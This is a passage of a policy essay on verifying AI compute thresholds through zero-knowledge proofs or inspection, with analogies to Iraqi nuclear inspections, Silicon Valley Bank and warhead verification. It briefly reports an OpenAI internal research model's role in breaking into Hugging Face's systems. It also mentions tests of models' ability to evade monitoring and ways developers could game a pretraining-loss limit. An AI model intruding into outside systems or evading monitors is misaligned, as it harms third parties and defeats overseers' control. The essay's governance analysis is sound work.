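With C(0) = 10^26 and g = 6, the requirement falls to 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The developer in the running example used 1.8 × 10^25 operations. With methods one year newer, a run of that size would produce a model about as capable as one that previously took 1.08 × 10^26 operations, just over the cap. The developer could still prove that it had used less than a fifth of the cap.

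The rate is uncertain. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites older research in which algorithmic improvements had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the requirement falls to 4.0 × 10^25 after one year and 1.6 × 10^25 after two. It falls tenfold in two and a half years, compared with about 15 months at the sixfold rate.

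The formula also assumes that progress is steady, that the developer has access to the new methods, and that these methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale and for every skill. None of these assumptions is quite true. A single discovery can match a year of ordinary progress, and developers keep their best methods secret. The last assumption matters most for safety, because lawmakers worry about particular abilities, such as helping to design a weapon, and an average over benchmarks may not predict those well.

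Even at the slower estimate, efficiency grows quickly compared with the pace of legislation. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. If the Legislature acts on the department's first recommendations during 2027 and a new figure applies from January 2028, efficiency will have grown about 36-fold at the faster rate, or about sixfold at the slower one, since the law took effect. The EU procedure is quicker. At the faster rate, efficiency grows by a factor of about 1.6 during the three months of waiting for objections, though the Commission would also need time to gather evidence and draft the change.

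### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that he attributed the low figures to rapid algorithmic progress.

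*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, and reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, had clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning. One commenter, Vladimir Nesov, had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, basing this partly on Anthropic's prices for them. He now thinks that some of them took less than a third of that. He also points out that, since Kaplan's claim was about "most" models, Anthropic's largest ones could have used more than 10^26.

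On these figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not be frontier models under California law, even though they include some of the most capable in the world. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the compute threshold, but it would not have to publish a report when releasing the smaller ones.

If Anthropic had said nothing and had only proved that each of these runs used at most 10^26 operations, the regulator would have received a series of passes identical to those from a developer whose models were years behind. It would probably have taken them as good news. Kaplan's post had the opposite effect because he connected the low totals with frontier capability and explained the connection. The proofs would have hidden how far below the threshold the runs were and the algorithmic progress that put them there.

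A regulator could recover part of this for models on public sale. If the law made developers link each proof to a named product, anyone could compare the proof with the product's test results and see that developers can now reach frontier capability with fewer than 10^26 operations. Such a proof would have corrected Nesov's estimate. But the regulator would still not know whether a run had used 9 × 10^25 operations or 2 × 10^25, which makes a large difference to how much it should lower the threshold. For models that developers used only internally, it would also have no public test results to compare with the proofs.

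Secrecy about total compute also distorts the estimates a regulator would need to update its rule. Suppose researchers compare two equally capable models released two years apart and conclude that the later one needed 36 times fewer operations, a sixfold reduction per year. If the later model actually used a third of the compute they assumed, the reduction was 108-fold, or more than tenfold per year. Kaplan's statement that outsiders overestimated Claude's compute suggests that some estimates of algorithmic progress are too low, unless the researchers overestimated the older models' compute by a similar factor.

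The disclosure matters for international agreements too. The LessWrong post raises the concern that it undermines plans to verify AI development by monitoring large clusters of chips, since a group with a smaller, unmonitored cluster might already be able to train a dangerous model. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that training Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods discovered since then save about a factor of three. Reproducing it would then take 10^26 operations, which is still a large training run. Both the post and the reply rely on guesses, because Anthropic has not published the total training compute for any particular model.

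### Filters, small developers and updates

Supporters of compute thresholds have long accepted most of these limitations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a threshold as a filter that picks out models for further scrutiny, and recommends that lawmakers pair it with a way to update the number. Compute suits this job because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Lawmakers can also accept a crude filter if an evaluation follows. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork, and the evaluators then find that the model is harmless.

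This reply answers the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models much better than the complaint that they miss dangerous ones, because evaluators never see a model that stays under the threshold. The reply also depends on further scrutiny, but under the cap in the running example, a developer that proves compliance has nothing more to do. SB 53 has a broader aim, which *Trust but Verify* describes as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. A regulator that received only proofs about the threshold would collect hardly any of that evidence.

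Thresholds also spare small developers, since only a well-funded organisation can afford a very large run. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the 10^25 threshold would not spare them. According to EconoTimes, he argues that smaller firms would bear costs that established laboratories can absorb more easily, and that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading frontier models.

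Kaplan's figures, published four days after Sacks spoke, weaken the comparison. If most of the year's Claude models used under 10^26 operations, they were less than ten times above the proposed cutoff, and a threshold near 10^27 would have missed all of them. The concern about costs is more serious. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million in chip time, which is too much for a university department but possible for a start-up. A run of 10^26 costs about $140 million. Lawmakers could address this by adding a test of company size, as California did with its $500 million revenue condition for the heavier duties, although a small company can also train a dangerous model.

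People who agree that a threshold is out of date may disagree about which way to move it. If lawmakers want to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, they have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. At the sixfold rate, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^24 within two years, which would bring in developers who spend about $4 million on a run. If lawmakers only want to catch the leading developers, they may have to raise the threshold as the largest runs grow. Sacks's comparison with 10^27 makes sense if that is the aim. A fixed level of danger is the better aim if the worry is that somebody will use a model to make a weapon, because a model that could help with this in 2026 will be no less dangerous in 2028, when far more people can afford to train one.

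The California Legislature recognised in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The state is also considering changes that have little to do with the compute threshold. Recommendations announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include independent testing throughout training and a power to cap the use of AI to design its successors.

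### Pretraining loss as a replacement

If operations are a poor measure, a regulator might do better with a different one. Shortly before Kaplan's disclosure, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, quote his suggestion of "common limits" based on this and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

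To calculate the loss, a tester takes a text of n tokens and records p(i), the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came in position i. Then:

loss = −(1/n) × [log p(1) + log p(2) + ... + log p(n)]

Perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better models have a lower loss. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

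Loss has a clear advantage over a count of operations because it falls when a better pretraining algorithm makes a model predict text better, however few operations the run used. Compliance with a loss limit should also be much easier to prove, because the developer would only have to prove that its committed model scores no better than the limit on an agreed text. Running the example model on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^18 operations, less than a quarter of a single training step.

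OpenAI's figures also show how quickly a limit could start to constrain developers. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models tested on text from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken 2.7 years at the earlier rate, but takes less than five months at the later one. The exact speed-up is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the way loss was measured might have produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of test text was small.

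Kaplan welcomed the proposal but described three drawbacks, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. One is that loss doesn't reflect progress from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a loss limit would have stopped the less capable model first. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. These scores are only roughly comparable because Anthropic did not test every model in the same way.

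Kaplan also thinks that developers could game the measure with almost no effort by adjusting training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays as capable as before. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing one, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Its developer could truthfully prove that it was far from the limit. In this respect loss is a worse predicate than compute, since lowering a count of operations takes some effort.

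A developer might even change its loss without meaning to. Models divide text into tokens differently, which Mowshowitz lists among the reasons scores are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 200 each. If one divides the page into 250 tokens and the other into 200 longer ones, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. A regulator could fix this by measuring loss per character. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared test set, but they are less confident that anyone could always say what counts as gaming. A developer may have good technical reasons to train for something other than predicting the next token.

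A limit on pretraining would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will depart from human intentions. Anthropic's models practise in thousands of environments, and he says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also worries that laboratories could use the time gained to find better ways of training. Larsen and colleagues raise the same concern about algorithms that developers discover but cannot yet use. These could leak to competitors, or produce a sudden jump in capability once somebody relaxed or broke the limit.

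Larsen and colleagues would still like developers to adopt the proposal. They expect it to slow progress and hope it would set a first standard that people could improve. They think auditors would probably notice the worst gaming. But the auditors in their proposal would have far more access than minimal disclosure allows. They would read the training algorithms and datasets, and might train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had suppressed.

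OpenAI's history suggests why a lasting predicate is so hard to choose. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of the company's progress came from reasoning models and other work after pretraining. A regulator that had adopted a loss limit in 2023 would have seen little change while the models became much more capable. If it had then switched to measuring only reinforcement learning, it would have missed the rapid improvement in pretraining that began in 2026. A regulator could track both, but it would need to know in advance that both mattered.

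Kaplan would keep loss as one measure alongside a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These other measures are closer to what lawmakers fear but much harder to turn into a predicate. For example, the result of a test for evading monitoring depends on the skill of the people who design it and on whether the model uses its full ability during the test. Kaplan's proposal therefore includes independent evaluators with access to the laboratories' internal processes.

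## What regulators discover when they can look beyond the rule

Evaluators who work inside a laboratory, as Kaplan proposes, can notice things that nobody sent them to look for. Most inspections are narrower. The inspector starts with a known question and checks whether the developer's answer is true. Even an inspector who catches a cheat finds only that somebody lied in answer to a known question. For example, when researchers measured Volkswagen's emissions on the road, everyone already knew that nitrogen oxides were harmful and that the law limited them.

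Discovery lets a regulator learn about things it hadn't thought to ask about. Suppose an official is adding up the operations in a training log and sees that the model spent weeks writing training exercises for its successor. The developer has told the truth and broken no rule, but the official now knows about a practice that lawmakers may want to consider.

Bamberger and colleagues note that existing law lets some information leak. Someone who reads another company's trade secret under a confidentiality agreement cannot forget it, and may do better work afterwards without breaking the agreement. A zero-knowledge proof stops this leakage completely. They warn that this could eliminate the "serendipitous, unanticipated discoveries" people make when they read more than they need, and make mistakes harder to find. They also worry that easy proofs could encourage too much secrecy. Redacting documents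 by hand is slow, so people sometimes disclose more than they have to, and an easy proof would remove that incentive.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against minimal disclosure can be set out in four lines:

1. A zero-knowledge proof conveys only the truth of its statement.
2. An unanticipated risk is not part of any statement that the regulator has asked the developer to prove.
3. The regulator has no other source of information about the training run.
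4. Therefore, the regulator cannot notice the risk.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

Premise 1 is true by definition, though it doesn't cover anything the developer publishes alongside the proof, such as a running total.

Premise 2 holds only for risks that don't change the answers to questions the regulator already asks, though it too looks like a definition. An unforeseen risk can change those answers. If a dangerous new method needed enormous training runs, for example, its users would exceed the cap, and the regulator would notice the missing proofs.

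A more efficient training method is a risk of this kind. The regulator cannot tell apart the proofs of the two developers described earlier, A and B, although B's method is ten times as efficient as A's. If B trains a model with 1.8 × 10^25 operations, A would need 1.8 × 10^26, well over the cap, to train one as capable.

Bayes' rule gives the effect on the regulator's beliefs:

odds of a new method after a pass = odds before × P(pass, new method) / P(pass, known method)

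Suppose the regulator starts by thinking there is a 5 percent chance that a given developer has a method like B's. If developers with and without such a method are equally likely to pass, the last fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 5 percent. If 98 percent of ordinary developers pass and every developer with the new method does, because it needs fewer operations, the probability rises to 5.1 percent. Now suppose the regulator could see both the total and the model's test results. If B's combination of low compute and high capability is a hundred times as likely with a new method as without one, the probability would rise from 5 to 84 percent.

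### How much information a pass contains

Information theory measures how much an answer tells someone by how surprising it is. An outcome with probability p conveys log2(1/p) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss conveys one bit. If 98 percent of developers pass a check, the average information per check is:

0.98 × log2(1/0.98) + 0.02 × log2(1/0.02)
= 0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.644
= 0.029 + 0.113
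≈ 0.14 bit

Most of this comes from the rare failures, which convey 5.6 bits each. A pass conveys only 0.03 bit, because the regulator expected it. In practice, a developer over the cap would probably submit no proof, and the missing proof would be as informative as a failure.

For comparison, suppose the regulator knows that a run used between 1.0 × 10^25 and 9.9 × 10^25 operations, and the developer reports the total to two significant figures. If the 90 possible values are equally likely, the report conveys 6.5 bits, about 46 times as much as the average check.

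These figures measure how surprising information is, which is a poor guide to its importance. A record of every cooling fan's speed during training might contain millions of bits and be no use to a regulator. If every developer obeyed the cap, the checks would convey no information, yet the cap would be a complete success. The small number is a reason to doubt that regulators can also learn about AI from compliance checks, but it doesn't count against using the checks to enforce a rule.

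### Nuclear inspectors in Iraq

The history of nuclear inspection partly tests the argument. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iraq joined in the 1970s, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear material. Iraq started a weapons programme anyway and hid it for a decade. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) explains that the inspectors' job in the 1980s was to verify the materials and installations that a country declared. Governments assumed that signatories would keep their word, so the system included no serious search for anything undeclared.

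Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, describes the consequences in *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, a training interview from PNNL, an American government laboratory. Inspectors had access to four locations at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. Most buildings were not inspected, and Iraq did secret work in them. Inspectors came every April and November, so Iraq could also use the inspected buildings for other work between visits. Its programme covered every stage from uranium extraction at a phosphate mine to a laboratory for producing the weapon.

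Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme only after the country lost the 1991 Gulf War, when a Security Council resolution let them go anywhere, at any time, and see any person or document they needed. A perfect cryptographic proof that all the declared material was in place would not have helped, because it would only have confirmed what inspectors were already checking.

Even so, discovery was slow. Iraq cleaned up its uranium enrichment plants and hid documents. The inspectors responded with unannounced visits and wiped surfaces to collect particles for analysis, and by the summer of 1991 Iraq had admitted to parts of the programme. It denied until 1995 that Al Atheer had been its centre for turning nuclear material into a weapon, although the inspectors had already had the site destroyed. That August the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes left the country. Iraq expected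 him to reveal what he knew, so it handed over large quantities of documents first.

Iraq is only partly an example of discovery, because the inspectors eventually found activity that the treaty already banned. The secret buildings are more like an undeclared training run, which compute accounting is supposed to rule out, than an unknown hazard in a declared run. The inspected buildings are closer to such a hazard, since the agency knew about them but not about everything Iraq could do there. For a decade, inspectors could check what they had asked about and still miss what the treaty existed to prevent.

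The case also weakens premise 3, because other sources did exist. Baute says that published material from the late 1980s clearly showed Iraq's interest in centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it, and that some countries' intelligence services knew something. Iraq was buying equipment wherever it could, which left traces. But it was also enriching uranium with electromagnets, using equipment it made almost entirely itself, and apparently nobody outside a small group in Iraq knew. Baute concludes that outside sources could have revealed that something was happening, but not all of it. He had an interest in defending his agency, but he admits that it could have looked at these sources, which does not flatter it.

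### From correct to complete declarations

The IAEA came to distinguish a correct declaration, in which everything listed is true, from a complete one, in which nothing is missing. An inspector can test correctness by checking each item on the list. Omitted items aren't on the list, so to test completeness the inspector has to look in places where the country says there is nothing to find.

The agency got practice in doing this in South Africa, which had secretly built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Member states then asked inspectors to report on whether the country's first declarations were both correct and complete, according to an IAEA booklet. PNNL's *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK*, another interview in the training series, draws a more specific lesson from Iraq, that stronger inspections had to provide assurance about undeclared activities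 at places the agency already knew.

In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, for countries to sign on top of their existing agreements. Inspectors on routine visits had generally been able to see only certain "strategic points" in declared facilities. A country that accepts the protocol must give them access to any place on a nuclear site and to other locations connected with producing or using nuclear fuel. It must also declare much more, including research on the fuel cycle and trade in listed equipment, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

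The inspectors' way of working also changed. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) calls the protocol the centrepiece of a shift away from routine accounting for declared material. The agency's governing bodies did not want the new visits to be mechanistic or systematic. IAEA (2014) later likewise contrasted pursuing technical objectives with "mechanistically carrying out safeguards activities".

An AI regulator that followed this example would need more than a full account of a developer's computing capacity, which can establish that no operations are missing without revealing what those operations did. The Additional Protocol covers research as well as material. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a description of the developer's training methods, the information developers most want to keep secret.

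How well the protocol works is harder to establish. Baute thinks inspectors with these powers would have prevented most of the secret work in Tuwaitha's undeclared buildings. This is plausible because the buildings were on a known nuclear site, but it is his judgement about a hypothetical case. He also warns against describing the protocol as access "anytime, anywhere", because it gives inspectors far less power than they had in Iraq after the war.

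The protocol also depends on each country's consent. By September 2002, 64 countries had signed it, and it was in force or provisionally applied in 27. Iran applied it provisionally from January 2016 and stopped in February 2021, after almost three years of pressure from American sanctions. A country that wants to hide something can withdraw or never sign. A national government can make access a legal duty for its own AI developers, but an international agreement on AI would face the same problem.

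### What a regulator can learn elsewhere

Premise 3 is also too strong for AI models sold to the public. Anyone can test such a model, and thousands of people may find abilities that its developer never mentioned. If developer B released its model, the test results could prompt a regulator to ask how B had trained it. Kaplan's disclosure shows that developers sometimes explain this voluntarily.

The incident reports that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require can reveal dangers nobody had thought to test for, although the reports usually arrive after something has gone wrong.

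Employees know far more than outsiders about how a company trains its models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists whistle-blower protection as one of four ways to check developers, along with human audits, software mechanisms and hardware mechanisms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistle-blower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness, because they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those responsible.

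Whistle-blowers are probably better at exposing cheating than at helping regulators make discoveries. An employee who knows that a run broke the cap knows there is something to report, but one who sees a much more efficient training method may think of it as good engineering rather than something to report. A regulator could invite reports about anything surprising, but employees would then reveal the trade secrets that minimal disclosure was meant to protect.

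Outsiders can also estimate how much computing a company does from its chip purchases, electricity use and satellite images of its data centres, but these don't show how the company uses that computing. Developer B's method resembles Iraq's electromagnetic programme because B can invent it in-house and it leaves no trail of purchases. If the method lets B use fewer chips, outsiders may even conclude that B has fallen behind.

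Outside sources can also raise false alarms. Between the end of 1998 and late 2002, Iraq had no nuclear inspectors. Baute recalls that people took pessimistic readings of unclear intelligence at face value, that satellite images could not show whether nuclear work was going on, and that defectors could invent stories nobody could check. Inspectors returned in November 2002. By March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the agency reported finding no evidence of a revived weapons programme. This assessment came too late to prevent the invasion, but later investigations supported it. An honest AI developer under suspicion could likewise benefit from letting inspectors see more than a proof.

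### Models that stay inside the company

Many of these sources disappear if a developer uses a model only internally. The public cannot test it, and no customers come across its failures. A developer may use a model to write code or conduct research for months before releasing it, or may never release it.

Regulators can still learn some things from incident reports when developers don't disclose their work. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had "the broadest confirmed role" (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). An incident can therefore bring an unreleased model to public attention, but this one had a victim outside the company. If a model did something similar within its developer's own network, it might leave no evidence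 visible to outsiders. Even in this case, the public learned about the internal model's role from OpenAI's own report.

Andrš argues that the EU's AI Act may cover models that a developer never releases. If so, some duties would apply to models kept inside the company. But a duty to report incidents works only if someone has defined an incident in advance and the developer recognises one when it happens. The UN board notes that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

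Whistle-blowers are the source least affected by a decision not to release a model, since the people who built it are still there. Outsiders can also still estimate computing capacity, but regulators can learn little about any particular model from those estimates. Premise 3 should therefore be that the regulator has few other sources and that the developer controls most of them. The conclusion is then that the regulator is likely to notice a new risk late or not at all, which is weaker than the original conclusion but still serious.

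### What examiners missed at Silicon Valley Bank

Access doesn't guarantee discovery. Examiners from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had supervised Silicon Valley Bank for years before it failed in March 2023. The bank relied on large, mostly uninsured deposits, many from technology companies backed by venture capital. It had invested heavily in long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. On 9 March depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the failure. The state regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

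The examiners had issued 54 formal findings since 2019, and a Federal Reserve table lists 31 that were still open when the bank closed. Thirteen of these concerned computer systems, data or information security. Six concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to raise enough cash to pay depositors. Only one concerned interest-rate risk, and it was issued less than four months before the bank closed. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors had concentrated on compliance processes and minor risks instead of the bank's financial soundness.

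Supervisors had nevertheless seen evidence of the danger. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, the bank had broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. Examiners saw breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no finding about them. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* explains that one examiner had two to three weeks to cover interest-rate risk and the investment portfolio, and sometimes liquidity and the bank's models. The bank's satisfactory rating also made a deeper review seem less urgent. Supervisors discussed holding one in 2022 but postponed it until the third quarter of 2023, and the bank failed before then.

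In April 2022 the bank changed its assumption about how long depositors would leave their money with it. Its model then showed less interest-rate risk, although the bank had not reduced the actual risk. If the bank had been proving compliance with its limit, this change could have turned a failure into a pass, at least for a while. Someone who could see the model could have asked why the assumption had changed. But the examiners, who had heard about the plan in January, documented no concerns that spring.

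While the bank was small enough for lighter supervision, examiners rated its liquidity as strong. In August 2021 a larger group with more specialists began a thorough examination, and by November it had issued the six liquidity findings, including that the bank's plans for raising cash in a crisis were unrealistic. Some of the bank's practices fell short of guidance that applied to banks of every size, so the earlier examiners could have noticed them. Even the larger group treated the weaknesses as problems with risk management and still believed that the bank had enough cash.

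Banks have always faced interest-rate risk and the possibility of a run. If bank examiners with extensive access can miss the importance of these dangers, AI inspectors may struggle to recognise new ones. A training log could contain clear signs of a new method that an official who has never trained a model would not recognise.

People still disagree about what went wrong. The 2023 review described supervision as slow and too dependent on consensus, but also blamed looser rules and pressure on staff to gather more evidence before acting. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that its staff wrote the review with hindsight and in less than seven weeks. The central bank later hired a consulting firm, Starling Trust Sciences, to conduct another review, and Bowman (2026) presented the first results in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. According to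 Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*, the findings attribute the failure to a culture of risk aversion and unclear responsibility for decisions, not to deregulation.

The new findings need some caution because they reassess three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). Senators had also questioned the consulting firm's independence because of its apparent ties to the official who designed the 2019 deregulation, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). But the dispute is mainly about why supervisors did so little with the information they had. Bowman says they knew about major vulnerabilities at least nine months before the failure (EconoTimes, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*). The 2023 review also found that they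 identified problems but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.

The chance that access leads to action can be written as a product:

P(action) = P(see the evidence) × P(recognise it, once seen) × P(act, once recognised)

Minimal disclosure pushes the first factor, the chance that inspectors see the evidence, towards zero for anything outside the predicate. How much a regulator loses depends on the other two factors. Suppose inspectors with full access have a 90 percent chance of seeing the evidence. If they are skilled and decisive, with an 80 percent chance of recognising it and an 80 percent chance of then acting, they act on about 58 percent of new dangers. If they recognise half of what they see and act on a fifth of that, they act on 9 percent. A government that gives up access therefore loses much more if it has good inspectors. One that plans to send a single official for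 three weeks would lose fairly little by accepting a proof instead.

The case of Silicon Valley Bank may make the later steps look worse than they usually are. Governments commission long reviews of banks that fail, but rarely of banks that examiners steered away from trouble. The inspections in Iraq in the 1980s also became famous because they missed a weapons programme. We can't tell from either case how often inspectors notice something unexpected and deal with it before it becomes news.

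## What confidentiality protects and whether inspection can protect it too

Letting inspectors see more of a developer's work helps them discover more but also increases what they can leak. The harm a leak would do depends on the secret, and a regulator enforcing a compute cap has much less need to see some secrets than others.

### Who a leak would hurt

Weights are the values of a model's parameters after training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards with a little further training. A leak therefore harms the developer and anyone endangered by misuse of the model. The model in the running example has 2 × 10^11 parameters, which take up 400 gigabytes at two bytes each. They fit on a portable drive, and the developer could never be sure of recovering every copy. But a regulator hardly needs the weights to check how many operations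 a run used.

Training methods are easier to leak. An employee can explain a better method in a few sentences, and a rival who hears it saves money on every later run, so the developer loses its lead. The leak may also harm the public, because a more efficient method lets more people train dangerous models below a compute threshold. But these are the secrets an inspector most needs to see in order to discover anything new.

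A leak of training data hurts the people who appear in it, such as in private messages or medical records, and the companies that licensed it to the developer. They usually have no say in what the developer discloses or to whom. A developer may also have a worse reason for hiding its data, such as having copied some of it unlawfully. Confidentiality is then against the interests of the people whose data it copied.

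Many developers rent chips from a cloud provider, whose other customers may include hospitals, banks and rival developers. Records of those customers' workloads could reveal an unannounced product or a line of research, even though the customers may have nothing to do with the training run under inspection.

State secrets include what a government's military models can do and where it keeps its chips. A rival that learned these secrets could use them to counter the models or choose targets, and no court could compensate the country afterwards.

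### Four reasons to show a regulator less

The case for minimal disclosure rests on four claims: secrets spread even when the people who see them obey the law, thieves target regulators, broad access invites searches without cause, and rival states will refuse to show more than a proof. These are drawbacks of disclosure, but they justify limiting a regulator to a proof only if they outweigh the value of what it would learn from seeing more.

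Contracts protect secrets poorly even against people who break their word. Bamberger and colleagues describe a lawsuit by TargetSmart, a data firm that works for Democratic campaigns. TargetSmart gave computer code and client information, under a nondisclosure agreement, to an investment firm that had expressed interest in funding a merger or partnership. It later alleged that the investment firm represented TargetSmart's chief competitor and had passed the secrets on. Such an agreement only lets the injured company sue afterwards for damages that are hard to prove.

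An honest inspector is a risk too, because she can't forget what she has read. If she later joins another developer, she can steer her new colleagues away from approaches she knows failed, without mentioning the method that worked.

How much inspectors add to this risk depends on how many people already know the secret. If each of n people has an independent chance p of leaking it in a year, then:

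P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it, a secret known to 500 employees leaks with probability 39.4 percent. Adding six inspectors raises this only to 39.7 percent. If only 20 employees know the secret, the same six inspectors raise the probability from 2.0 to 2.6 percent, an increase of almost a third. The formula also leaves out the risk that inspectors who visit several developers could carry a method from one to the next. Spillover is therefore a serious objection to letting inspectors see a few closely held methods, but a weak objection to letting them see most other information.

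Storing records with a regulator exposes them to theft. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which American companies file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and read earnings announcements before publication. The Commission later accused a group of traders of making more than $4 million from them. A regulator that stored the training records of ten developers would be a more tempting target than any one of them. This is a good reason not to give a regulator copies, but a much weaker reason to stop inspectors from reading the records on the developer's own machines, because a thief would still have to break into the developer to get them.

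Businesses in other industries already face the danger of searches without cause. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a safety inspector asked to search an Idaho plumbing and electrical business that nobody had complained about, and the owner refused. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant, but that a judge could issue one without evidence of a violation if the agency had chosen the business under a neutral general plan. An AI regulator could likewise choose developers by lot and log every file its inspectors open. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that unrestrained verification could centralise information and power, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. These safeguards work if the government obeys its own courts. A proof of compliance gives some protection even if the government doesn't, but only while the developer can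 still refuse to disclose more.

Rival states may accept foreign inspectors on site and still refuse to reveal designs, so the claim about them is too strong. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for years, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. The inspectors watched the gates and could examine shipments large enough to hold a banned missile, but they had no right to study how the plants built their missiles.

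*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests interviewing staff. Interviews are simple and have precedents, but their reliability depends on whether people can lie undetected. The paper also proposes small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. Such a cluster could repeat part of a declared training run to see whether the results match, and analyse the data without releasing it. These clusters would allow more varied checks than a single proof, but much of the hardware still has to be developed and tested.

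### Comparing warheads without seeing them

Nuclear weapon designs are the clearest case of a secret that a state will not show inspectors. If two countries agreed to dismantle warheads, each would need to know that the other was dismantling real ones. An image of the inside of a warhead would show whether it was real, but it would also reveal the design, which could expose weaknesses or help another country build a bomb.

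In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads without revealing what either looks like. The inspector first needs a genuine warhead as a reference, perhaps chosen at random from missiles in service, where a country would be unlikely to keep dummies. The reference and the warhead awaiting dismantlement are then each placed in a beam of high-energy neutrons. Detectors behind each warhead count the neutrons that get through. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts form a secret image.

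The host country hides the image by preloading the detectors with its negative. Suppose every detector should end at 1,000 counts. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector and 450 to another, the host preloads the first with 700 counts and the second with 550. After the exposure, every detector behind a genuine warhead reads about 1,000, so the inspector sees a blank picture.

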